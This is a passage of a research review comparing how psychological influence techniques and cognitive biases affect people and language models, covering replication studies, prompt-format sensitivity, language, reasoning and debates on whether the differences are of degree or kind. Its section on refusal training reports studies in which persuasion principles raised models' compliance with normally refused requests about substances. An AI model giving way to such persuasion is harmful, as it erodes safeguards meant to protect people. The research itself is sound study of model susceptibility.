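Nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were additive, but there were enough other answers to allow a comparison. In an older experiment, the answers often varied too little for that. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) took the studies for *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* from Many Labs 2, which had repeated 28 psychological findings on thousands of people. They ran the 14 studies that could be turned into plain text about 1,000 times each on text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5. Griffin and colleagues had used the same model.

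The planned analysis was impossible for six of the 14 studies because at least 99% of runs gave the same answer to a central question. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect because the model answered questions of taste or morality as if they had one correct answer.

In one of the six, participants say whether they would travel to a distant branch of a shop to save money. The saving is the same in both conditions, but it applies to a cheap item in one and an expensive item in the other. In Many Labs 2, 49% of people would make the trip for the cheap item and 32% for the expensive one, an odds ratio of 2.06. GPT-3.5 chose to make the trip in all 520 runs of each condition.

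It is tempting to call this an effect of zero. But the standard deviation is zero as well, so Cohen's d cannot be calculated, and neither can the odds ratio:

$$d = \frac{0}{0} \qquad \text{OR} = \frac{520/0}{520/0}$$

Suppose the model's true probability of going is 99.9999% for the cheap item and 99.99% for the expensive one. The odds are about a million to one and ten thousand to one, so the odds ratio is 100, many times the human value. Yet the chance of seeing no refusals in 520 runs is above 99.9% for the cheap item and about 95% for the expensive one. An experimenter would most likely see 100% in both conditions, as if the discount had made no difference.

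All 520 answers were identical, so the true rate of the other answer is unlikely to exceed about 0.6%, and the discount can hardly change what a user sees in reply to this question. But we can't estimate from these data how strongly the same manipulation would affect answers to a question where the model was less certain.

Another of the six studies shows how an effect can hide behind uniform answers. Participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, either for certain or with a 1% chance of receiving what they chose. GPT-3.5 chose the kiss every time in both conditions. When Park's team listed the money first instead, it still always chose the certain kiss, but it chose the 1% chance of a kiss only 54% of the time. Swapping the options therefore turned an apparent effect of zero into one of 46 points. (Among people in Many Labs 2, the difference was 4 points in the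 same direction.)

The order of the options also determined some of the uniform answers. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs when that option came last, and as strongly liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the list. Other answers were more stable. In all 1,030 runs, the model judged it impermissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. It gave the same answer in 982 more runs, even though those runs assigned it a random age, race, religion and education.

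Some results that "could not be analysed" still show a difference between conditions. In the trolley study, GPT-3.5 approved of diverting the trolley towards one person in 36% of runs and never approved of pushing the man. This is a clear difference in the same direction as in humans, but the planned statistic could not be used because one condition had no variation.

In the eight studies that Park's team could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings, while Many Labs 2 had reproduced four with people. Three of the model's results went the opposite way from those of the original studies:

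- People's satisfaction with their relationship normally rises with their satisfaction with life. In GPT-3.5's answers, the correlation was negative. The study was designed to test whether asking about the relationship first strengthens the correlation, and the order of the questions had no detectable effect on the model.
- People think a teacher is slightly more likely to call on them if they have not prepared for class (d = 0.18 in Many Labs 2), as though they had tempted fate. GPT-3.5 thought this much less likely (d = −2.49).
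- In the original version of a study on prejudice, people saw a director's encouragement of kissing as more intentional when the kissing was homosexual than when it was heterosexual. Many Labs 2 found no such difference, and GPT-3.5 saw the encouragement as less intentional (d = −0.58).

Only the teacher result is clearly a reversed effect. In the satisfaction result, the relationship between two answers is reversed and question order has no effect. The kissing result reverses a finding that Many Labs 2 did not replicate in people.

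Near-uniform answers can also make an effect look very large. In Many Labs 2, people judged a scarf that was expensive for a scarf to be a more generous gift than a coat that was cheap for a coat, even though the coat cost more (d = 0.78). GPT-3.5 showed the same effect, with d = 9.25. Park's team attributes the larger effect partly to how little the model's ratings varied within each condition, the same cause as for the missing effects.

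### Many reproduced effects, and some that people never showed

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. When Cui and colleagues repeated 156 experiments on three later models, uniform answers spoiled far fewer of the replications, less than 3%. The newer models may explain the improvement, but the questions probably matter too, because a model is more likely to give the same answer every time when choosing between two options than when rating something on a scale.

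The experiments came from 50 randomly chosen articles in management and psychology journals. All of them used written scenarios, and the researchers excluded any that relied on real-life experience, priming or group interaction. A result counted as reproduced if the model's effect was significant and in the same direction as the human one. The models reproduced roughly three quarters of main effects, so absent and reversed effects were the exception in this kind of experiment.

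Regardless of statistical significance, GPT-4's effects went in the same direction as the human effects in 79.7% of cases, so about one in five went the opposite way. Many of these reversals were probably small differences due to chance. Interactions matched the human direction in only 61.8% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4 reproduced only 41.5% of the effects that involved race, compared with 76.8% of those that did not. Cui's team attributes the gap to models being trained to give socially acceptable answers. If a study finds that people judge two job applicants differently by race, a model that has learned not to do so will show no effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced race-related effects almost as often as others (77.8% against 81.0%), so training can evidently differ in this respect.

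Cui's team also reports that the models' effects were two to three times as large as people's. That figure uses Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation that stretches values close to 1. It averaged 0.27 for people and 0.52 for GPT-4. The plain correlations averaged 0.246 and 0.336, which makes GPT-4's effects only 37% larger. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from a small number of near-perfect correlations, which can easily occur when results vary little between runs. Still, in 43% of comparisons, GPT-4's entire confidence interval lay above the human one.

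The models often produced a significant main effect where the human study had found none, the reverse of Park's missing effects. Cui's team offers two explanations. Models do not get tired or distracted, so their data may show weak effects that noise hides in human data. Alternatively, the effects may be false positives.

The adapted prompts, which highlighted whatever a model had overlooked, may also have created effects that the original wording would not have had. The researchers found that experiments with adapted prompts were no more likely than others to reproduce a human effect. This suggests that the adaptations did not create the effects models share with people, but it leaves open whether they created the effects seen only in models.

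### Preferences and beliefs

Park's and Cui's experiments differ in too many ways to show how models change as they advance. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared older and more advanced models within four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that has not been peer reviewed. For each family, they tested an older model and a small and a large version of a more advanced one.

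One study separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. In one classic preference problem, people who have just received $1,000 choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most take the $500. In another version, they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most take the gamble. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000, so only the wording, as gains or losses, can explain the switch.

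More advanced models showed more human biases on preference questions but fewer on belief questions, which have a correct answer. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

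Two longer tasks gave similar results. People who forecast a random series tend to expect high or low values to last longer than they do. Small models made the same mistake, while larger models forecast more accurately. People who invest using share-price charts are influenced by how visually striking a chart is, and larger models were influenced more strongly than small ones.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback during post-training makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers. The first part fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had an omission bias and the pretrained version did not. But the classic problems are famous, and textbooks give the correct answers to the probability questions while mainly describing what most people choose in the preference questions. A larger model could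 therefore show both trends just because it had absorbed more textbooks.

An answer counts as human-like if it matches the one most people gave, so a model that gives the majority answer every time would pass, even if people split 60 to 40. A model can therefore be "more human-like" in this sense and still show the uniformity that Park's team found. All the models in the paper have since been replaced, and six questions are too few to show a trend that would reliably extend to their successors.

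### Rewordings that change the meaning

Models in the previous section's moral dilemmas changed their advice when the wording changed but the facts did not. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tests the opposite case, in which a small change in wording changes the facts. The researchers reworded 30 short descriptions of behaviour, changing as little as one letter in each. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

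| Description | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Rewording a description changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. Ratings of the original and reworded descriptions correlated at .54 for people and .99 for GPT-4o mini. The model's ratings correlated with people's at .99 on the original descriptions but only .53 on the reworded ones, so a test using only the originals would have made the model look like an excellent substitute for people.

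The researchers conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning, but their other results make this conclusion too broad. Llama 3.1 70B moved by 1.18 points, and its offshoot Centaur moved by 1.25. Both effects were smaller than the human one, but still present. The correlations between the two models' original and reworded ratings (.80 and .83) were not significantly higher than people's once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. However, a separate analysis found that people and these two models responded differently to the rewordings.

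The instructions explained that surprising words were not errors, which made it less likely that the models took "shave" for a misprint. People probably overlooked some of the changed words too, since they gave an average rating of +1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection. Even so, GPT-4o mini clearly missed an important difference when it gave nearly identical ratings to freeing innocent prisoners and freeing guilty ones.

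### Whether less bias means better decisions

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) question two assumptions behind the way researchers usually welcome the absence of a bias in a model and try to remove the biases that remain. Their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, is a short comment without new data.

Biases can be useful. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. A doctor may choose the positive wording because the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who responds to it may then be using real information. A model that ignored the wording would be more consistent but would miss that information.

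Removing a model's biases does not make it neutral, contrary to the other assumption. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians that could turn and hit one instead. A car with a bias towards inaction drives on, and removing the bias makes it turn, but both are moral choices. Whoever corrects a bias therefore has to decide which outcome is better, and the answer may differ between cultures and situations.

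This argument is persuasive for moral dilemmas and many preferences, where there is no agreed standard. It is much less persuasive for Bini and colleagues' belief questions, because a forecast that exaggerates persistence is less accurate. Dentella's team extends the point about neutrality to biases found only in models, such as the yes–no bias, but it is hard to see what a preference for the word "no" could contribute to a decision.

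Their title claims only that less biased models are not *necessarily* better, and GPT-3.5's answers about the distant shop support that. Because the saving was the same in both conditions, a consistent shopper should give the same answer in both, and the model did so more reliably than people. But a model that always answered "go", regardless of the saving or the length of the journey, would also have passed this test.

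## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases used different models, tasks and human data, so an average of their results would mean little. The table compares them, with two rows for the first case because it covered two techniques.

| Technique | Models and year of study | Human comparator | Outcome | Do the human moderators reappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | GPT-3, 2023 | Group in the same study | Between similar and amplified | Yes: no boost for people or model after an earlier truth rating |
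| Populist framing | GPT-3, 2023 | Earlier experiment | Amplified | No: relative deprivation did not change the effect |
| Cialdini's principles | GPT-4o mini, 2025; three reasoning models, 2026 | General literature | Same direction, relative size unknown | Not tested |
| One-sided essay | GPT-4o, 2025 | Earlier experiments | Probably amplified | Free choice mattered to the model, but not in the largest human experiment |
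| Wrong majority | 12 open models, 2026 | Earlier experiments | Weakened | Partly: difficulty and group identity did, a single dissenter did not |
| Defaults and other nudges | Eight models, 2025; six models, 2026 | Earlier experiments | Mostly amplified | Partly: models were worse at ignoring useless discounts |
| Wording of moral dilemmas | Four models, 2025 | Group in the same study | Amplified | No: models also preferred inaction in group dilemmas, where people did not |
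| Tasks that invite adding | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2026 | Group in the same study | Bias amplified | Efficiency did in one test of four |

Nearly every technique moved models in the same direction as people. This agreement is less impressive because researchers mostly chose well-known effects they had reason to expect. When Cui and colleagues instead took experiments from randomly chosen articles, the effects on GPT-4 went in the same direction as those on people about 80% of the time.

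The effects differ in size, and no single multiplier converts a human effect into a model's. Blaming immigrants lowered GPT-3's agreement nearly eight times as much as people's, while a wrong majority swayed the 12 open models less than half as often as it swayed Asch's participants. The moderators match least well. In most of the cases that tested any, at least one moderator found in people was absent in the models.

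The type of human comparison seems to affect what researchers conclude. The strongest claim of resemblance, that models are "parahuman", comes from the only case that relied on the general literature instead of specific human results. The moral dilemmas and the addition tasks, which both had a human group, produced clear mismatches. This is partly because researchers can't discover that a moderator is missing without measuring it in people. Three cases with their own human group are too few to establish a pattern, but the weaker design, which lacks such a group, is more common. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) lists 15 earlier studies of biases in models. Ten relied on established findings about people, one reused earlier human data, two had no human baseline, and only two had a full one.

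### Prompt format

A model's answer can depend on features of a prompt that a person would barely notice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested 53 tasks in ten random layouts each, changing only details such as spacing, capitalization, or the separator between a heading and its text. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and in one case, with LLaMA-2-13B, it reached 76. Layout also affected which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different layout.

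Those models are long out of date, and some of the sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven later models on factual and mathematical questions in 12 templates. One common automatic scoring method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers. With that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on one test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. The standard deviation was half a point when another language model judged whether the written answers were correct.

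An average can stay steady even when individual answers change. Hua's team also had people check a sample of the replies, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of questions. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. A benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, but the essay experiment had one main topic and four ratings, so a quirk of wording was much less likely to cancel out.

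Questions of opinion, which most influence experiments use, are less stable than questions of fact. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, put both kinds to models from four families and measured how often a model gave its most common answer to each question:

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of versions of question $i$, and $n_i(y)$ is the number of those versions that received answer $y$. A score of 1 means the answer never changed. The average across all the changes tested was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. Paraphrasing the instruction changed few answers (0.938 for factual questions and 0.888 for opinions), while a new layout changed more, especially for opinions (0.873 and 0.743).

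Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, with scores of 0.485 and 0.328. The first score is suspiciously low. One of the factual tests was ARC, a set of school science questions, and Hua's team found that even the small models answered more than 80% of them correctly. Models that accurate should usually choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the researchers matched answers after shuffling the options. The results for layout and paraphrase are safer to rely on.

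More detail in a prompt can also reduce some biases and increase others. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, wrote 220 decision scenarios with psychologists and gave them to 45 models at five levels of detail. They scored each model's resistance, the share of its answers that did not show the bias. With the most detailed prompts, resistance to judging a risk by a vivid example rose from 72% to 87%, but resistance to blaming someone's character for what their circumstances might explain fell from 67% to 54%.

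Prompt layout does not by itself bias comparisons with people in a fixed direction. If a layout shifts the treatment and control answers equally, the shift cancels out. But a layout can also change how strongly a model reacts to the technique, which makes studies disagree with one another. The errors become one-sided if researchers adjust their prompts until a technique works, because that favours large effects.

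Using the same wording for people and models does not by itself make a comparison fair. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions, options and scales that people had been given, but acknowledges that the models might favour an option for its position or label. Oh and Demberg had shown how much such labels can matter. A fairer comparison would vary the order and labels of the options for both groups and average the results.

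### Language

Nearly all of these comparisons used English prompts. Grander and colleagues tested 169 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in English, Hebrew and Russian. They asked whether "yes" or "no" is more common in the language. They also described an airport rule that anyone flying abroad must show a passport, and asked which passengers an agent should check. The agent should check the passenger flying abroad and the one who shows only an identity card, but many people also choose the passenger with a passport or forget the one with the card. These tasks measure errors of judgement, not influence, but they show how much a comparison can depend on language.

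| Correct answers | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, people | 28% | 67% | 19% |
| Common word, GPT-4o | 3% | 84% | 92% |
| Passport rule, people | 19% | 29% | 49% |
| Passport rule, GPT-4o | 84% | 88% | 45% |

On the passport rule, GPT-4o beat people by 66 points in English but about matched them in Russian. An experimenter who tested only in Russian would have concluded that GPT-4o and people perform similarly. The other two models scored at least 95% in every language, so GPT-4o's weakness in Russian is not general to language models.

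The word question is harder to interpret because its correct answer depends on the language. "No" is more common in English and Hebrew, and "yes" in Russian, so anyone who always said "yes" would be right only in Russian. The human samples also differed, because Grander's team recruited volunteers through Facebook groups and similar channels and let them choose their language. The Russian speakers may have been better at such puzzles, but that cannot explain why GPT-4o's score changed.

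Language has no fixed effect on the comparison either. It mainly limits how far an English result applies.

### Repeated runs and perfect scores

Grander and colleagues ran each model as many times as they had human participants and analysed each run as if it were a person. In Russian, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the word question correctly in all 53 runs, compared with 10 of 53 people. Ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, breaks down when one group is always right, so it gave this difference a p-value of .989, which would normally indicate no evidence of a difference.

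The researchers therefore used a corrected version of the method, which gave an odds ratio of 443. In a simple comparison like this one, the correction amounts to adding half an observation to each count:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{53.5/0.5}{10.5/43.5} \approx 443$$

If they had run Claude 530 times and it had been right every time, the same calculation would have given an odds ratio of about 4,400, even though the model was the same. When answers are uniform, the size of an odds ratio depends partly on how many runs the experimenter chooses. This biases comparisons towards amplification, as low variance does with Cohen's d.

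### Famous experiments and disputed effects

Many of these experiments appear in textbooks, which can affect a model's results in two ways. Dentella and colleagues point out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text. A model may show the published effect if that text describes the bias, as with cognitive dissonance. But if the text explains the correct answer, the model may give that answer, making the bias look weak or absent.

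For the passport question, Grander's team changed the story of a famous logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in the 1960s. They told the models, but not the people, to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles and treat the question as new. The two groups therefore got different prompts, and nobody can check whether a model obeyed the instruction. Claude's and Gemini's near-perfect scores could reflect sound logic or a remembered solution.

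The published human effects are often too large, which makes models look less susceptible by comparison. The first door-in-the-face experiment, for example, found a much larger effect than the later average. Choice affects GPT-4o's attitudes about as much as it affects people's in the older meta-analyses, but more than it does in the replication in 39 laboratories. In the supplement to *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr and colleagues acknowledge some of this debate by citing a 2024 paper by Pauer, Linne and Erb on the "illusion of choice" in such experiments.

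Both problems can occur together. If a model has learned an exaggerated effect from the literature, and researchers then compare the model with that literature, the two will agree closely but both will overstate the effect in people.

### Refusal training

A model's refusal training sets its baseline compliance rate, which limits how far a technique can change its answers. In the 2026 Wharton study, persuasion raised compliance from 35% to 51%, an odds ratio of 1.9. The same odds ratio would raise compliance from 2% to just under 4%, an increase about one-ninth as large in percentage points.

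Persuasion tends to show little or no effect on requests that are strictly refused, and a larger effect on requests with baseline compliance in the middle of the range. Meincke and colleagues chose their six substances from that middle range. Baseline compliance still varied widely between the substances, and persuasion raised it for all six. This makes it more credible that an effect exists, but its average size in percentage points still depends on the choice of requests.

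Refusals also complicate experiments on opinions. When ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to judge a dilemma because it was an AI, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up that asked it to pick one of the options. This avoids gaps in the data, but the model then answers under some pressure that people did not face. Training can also remove an effect altogether, which is probably why GPT-4 reproduced so few of the effects that involved race.

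### More reasoning

Reasoning does not protect models from influence in general, since persuasion still worked in the 2026 Wharton study, which tested models only with reasoning switched on.

Where researchers compared models with and without reasoning, the results depended on the technique:

- The 12 open models followed a wrong majority about half as often when they reasoned first.
- In the grocery shop, high reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the default but raised the odds of choosing the product with the satisfaction label by 71%.
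- In Huang's dilemmas, reasoning greatly reduced the preference for "no" in two Claude models and gave GPT-5.4 mini a preference for "yes".
- In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues found that a request to think step by step left the models just as open to nudges.

Most of these cases fit the explanation for the grocery shop, which is that reasoning weakens uninformative influences and leaves the others intact or stronger. For instance, a model that works out an answer for itself has less reason to follow a mistaken group. GPT-5.4 mini is an exception, because reasoning did not weaken the effect of the word "yes", which is no reason to approve of anything. The basket game is only weak evidence either way, because its models were older and were prompted to think step by step rather than trained to reason.

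Knipper and colleagues' scores also allow a comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones, though they include no data on people. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, resisted all eight biases better than Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size and family, with average resistance of 80% compared with 69%. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 73.8%, almost the same as the ordinary Llama 3.3 at 74.0%, and was better on some biases and worse on others.

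### Newer models

The average rise in compliance from persuasion fell from 39 points in the 2025 study to 16 points in 2026. Newer models may be harder to influence, but the requests and the scoring also changed, and the compliance of GPT-4o, an older model, had already changed by no more than about 6 points in the pilot. Making a small request first still raised compliance by 36 points in 2026.

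A comparison of two versions of one model, with the same questions, is more informative. Knipper and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Resistance to | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same facts in positive or negative terms) | 32% | 68% |
| Loss aversion (turning down a good gamble for fear of a loss) | 38% | 74% |
| Anchoring (relying on the first number mentioned) | 68% | 81% |
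| Stereotyping (guessing a job from someone's clothes) | 40% | 41% |
| Vivid examples | 90% | 89% |

The newer model improved greatly on some biases and not at all on others. It had little room to improve on vivid examples, but plenty on stereotyping. The researchers extracted each answer automatically, by matching words and judging the tone around them, which can exaggerate differences. They also counted some reasonable caution as bias, such as taking 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average. Neither problem is likely to explain why the model gained 36 points on one bias and almost none on another.

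The other cases show no general decline in susceptibility. GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated statements as truer, but two other models released long after GPT-3 did. With reasoning off, the six models in the 2026 grocery shop experiment kept the default 84% to 100% of the time. Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models made fewer errors on questions with a correct answer but had more human-like preferences, including human biases.

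The addition tasks come closest to a fair comparison of two model generations with people, because Uhler and colleagues recruited a new human group for each study. Between the two studies, people's share of additive answers barely changed, while the models' share rose by 25 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was much better than GPT-4 at solving the grids.

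## Whether the comparisons show a difference only in degree

The rise in additive answers from GPT-4 to GPT-4o fits the view that people and models differ only in degree, because both models share a human bias and it is stronger in the newer one. The 12 open models were unaffected by a lone dissenter, which fits the view less well, because a lone dissenter removes most of a group's influence on people. People can mean at least three things by this view, and how much either result matters depends on which one they mean.

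| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction: techniques that move people move models the same way | Matched comparisons on techniques that nobody chose for their fame | A technique that moves only one of the two, or moves them in opposite directions |
| Same process: the techniques work on both for the same sort of reason | Shared moderators, and experiments that alter the supposed cause inside the model | Models lack a moderator that the human explanation requires |
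| Same act: using a technique on a model is the same sort of thing as using it on a person | An account of what manipulation acts on in a person, and reason to think models have it | Models lack what manipulation acts on |

### Effects in the same direction

The claim that effects go in the same direction in people and language models has the most support. Most of the effects that Cui and colleagues tested went the same way in GPT-4 as in people, and some moderators, such as task difficulty in the conformity experiments, also apply to models. This overlap is to be expected because language models learn from human text.

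The claim that people and models differ only in degree does not hold as a general rule. Whether agreeing means saying "yes" or "no" shifts some models' responses by tens of points and people's by fewer than five. Other factors, such as the presence of a dissenter, can affect people more than models.

A difference purely of degree should also leave a mark in the numbers. If a model responds as people do but $k$ times as strongly, the same $k$ should apply to a technique's effect and to whatever modifies that effect:

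$$E_{\text{model}} = k \times E_{\text{human}}$$

Griffin and colleagues' data on populist framing allow a rough check. Blaming immigrants lowered willingness to act by 0.243 points in people and 1.090 points in GPT-3, so $k$ is about 4.5. In people, each extra point of relative deprivation offset 0.086 points of the drop. If GPT-3 differed only in degree, its offset would be about 0.39, but it was −0.025. The researchers drew each simulated participant's traits separately, which may explain some of the mismatch, so this one case is only weak evidence. The same calculation would work for any comparison that measures a moderator in both groups.

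The models also differ so much from one another that "people versus models" may be the wrong division. On the yes–no bias, for example, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning appears much closer to people than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference in kind would require a feature that nearly all models share and people lack, and none of the influences tested in these experiments clearly reveals one.

### Fair tests

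Psychologists who study infants have long had to decide whether a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in mind. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall but to lack control of their hands.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to explain a distinction that comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Firestone argues that researchers should compare people and machines only after allowing for the different constraints on their performance, and describes three ways to do it, with examples from image recognition:

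- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a program label a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, fooling it took visible, doglike changes, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called them dogs.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the program's own labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
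- Fit the task to each. People's ability to recognise a picture from a small patch collapses below a certain size, while a program's seemed to fade gradually. When researchers chose the patches to suit the program, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

Influence experiments could use all three approaches. In the repetition experiment, researchers could remove parts of the model's record of the earlier statements, or keep the first list on the screen for people. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou adapted Asch's task to the models by replacing the lines with missing words.

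Some differences remain even when the test is fair. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that could be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. For machines, Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Giving the networks human limits would not close this gap, because people do better at the task. People and networks also had the same two answers to choose from.

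Hardly any of the differences in susceptibility have been checked this way. Nobody seems to have given people the written version of the group experiment, so the setting could still explain why the dissenter had no effect. The yes–no bias is more likely to be a real difference, since Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas. Cherep and colleagues gave models examples of human play in their basket game, and the models were still sensitive to nudges, so unfamiliarity with the game is a less likely explanation.

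### Hidden susceptibility

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how close behaviour comes to a standard of success, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as proof of a missing capacity, when something unrelated to the capacity may have caused the failure.

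In one of their examples, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two. The second method often gives better results, because the model does not also have to make explicit judgements about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about pretrained models, which may fail a false-belief test because of its answer format even though their probabilities favour the right answer.

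The same method could recover effects that uniform answers hide, such as any effect of the discount on GPT-3.5's choice to travel to the distant shop. With access to the model's probabilities, a researcher could calculate it directly:

$$\log \text{OR} = \log\frac{p_{\text{cheap}}}{1-p_{\text{cheap}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{expensive}}}{1-p_{\text{expensive}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing to travel in each condition.

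The analogy with competence is limited, however, because being swayed by repetition is not success at a task. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" with little computation and "glow sticks" with more, so it is reasonable to say that it could solve the problem but needed more time. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash keeps preselected products far more often without reasoning than with it, neither rate is a better measure of its susceptibility. People also respond differently when they are rushed, so a fair comparison would have to match hurried people with models that answer at once, and careful people with models that reason.

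### Different causes of the same response

Even when a model's response closely matches a person's, it could have a different cause. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating. Similar results are therefore not enough to show that a technique works on people and models through the same process. How much more evidence is needed depends partly on one's view of the mind.

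Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to, regardless of what it is made of. An octopus and a person could therefore both be in pain, although their nervous systems are very different. On this view, if flattery has the same role in a model as in a person, the two share a kind of response, even if different mechanisms produce it.

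Millière and Rathkopf defend a related position. They argue against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from the human one. For example, a model that has learned a general way to add numbers can add even if people use a different method. A lookup table of memorised sums would lack that competence because it could not handle a new sum.

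Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for studying models, but not as a list of requirements. This is their answer to the objection that models should be judged by the human standard because human minds are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human text. If the definition of an ability included the biology behind it, no computer could have that ability, whatever the experiments showed. They therefore propose comparing algorithms, the steps by which each system gets from input to output, and ignoring the hardware.

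This argument is a good defence against the charge that a model's response is fake, but it gives much less support to the claim that the process is the same as in people. A model that adds by an unfamiliar method really can add, but it adds differently from people. Likewise, someone who argues that models truly conform, but through a different process, has given up the claim that the process is shared.

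A functionalist would also want more than one matching result. On this view, a state's function includes the conditions that switch it on and off, so missing moderators matter here too. For example, embarrassment at disagreeing alone should fade when someone else disagrees first. Dissonance should depend on having written the essay oneself, and Cummins and colleagues challenged Lehr and colleagues on this point.

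The origins of a response are weaker evidence. Llama 3.1 may have acquired its omission bias in post-training, but people may also learn caution from others' disapproval, and two systems can learn the same process in different ways.

Experiments on the model's internal activity would give more direct evidence. Researchers could look for activity that rises when a user flatters the model, then suppress it and see whether flattery stops working while good arguments still work. The suppression step is essential because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, a pattern found inside a network may contribute little to its behaviour. None of the seven comparisons included such an experiment. Even a clear result would explain only the model's response, since the causes of many human effects, such as attitude change after writing an essay, are still in dispute.

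Comparisons between people and models can easily overrate the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term anthropofabulation for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example from grammar, where critics may expect near-perfect scores from models but excuse people's mistakes as slips. A critic of the parahuman claim could make the same error by saying that models merely continue patterns while people weigh reasons. People do not always weigh reasons, since they can find a statement truer because they saw it a few minutes earlier.

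### Models as role-players

Another argument against a shared process is that a model contains no settled individual for a technique to influence. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, much as an improvising actor does. The instructions and the conversation so far describe the character, and the model continues the text as such a character might.

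Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that agrees to think of an object may not have picked one, and can produce each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They conclude that many possible characters remain open in the same way, and that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no literal beliefs or intentions.

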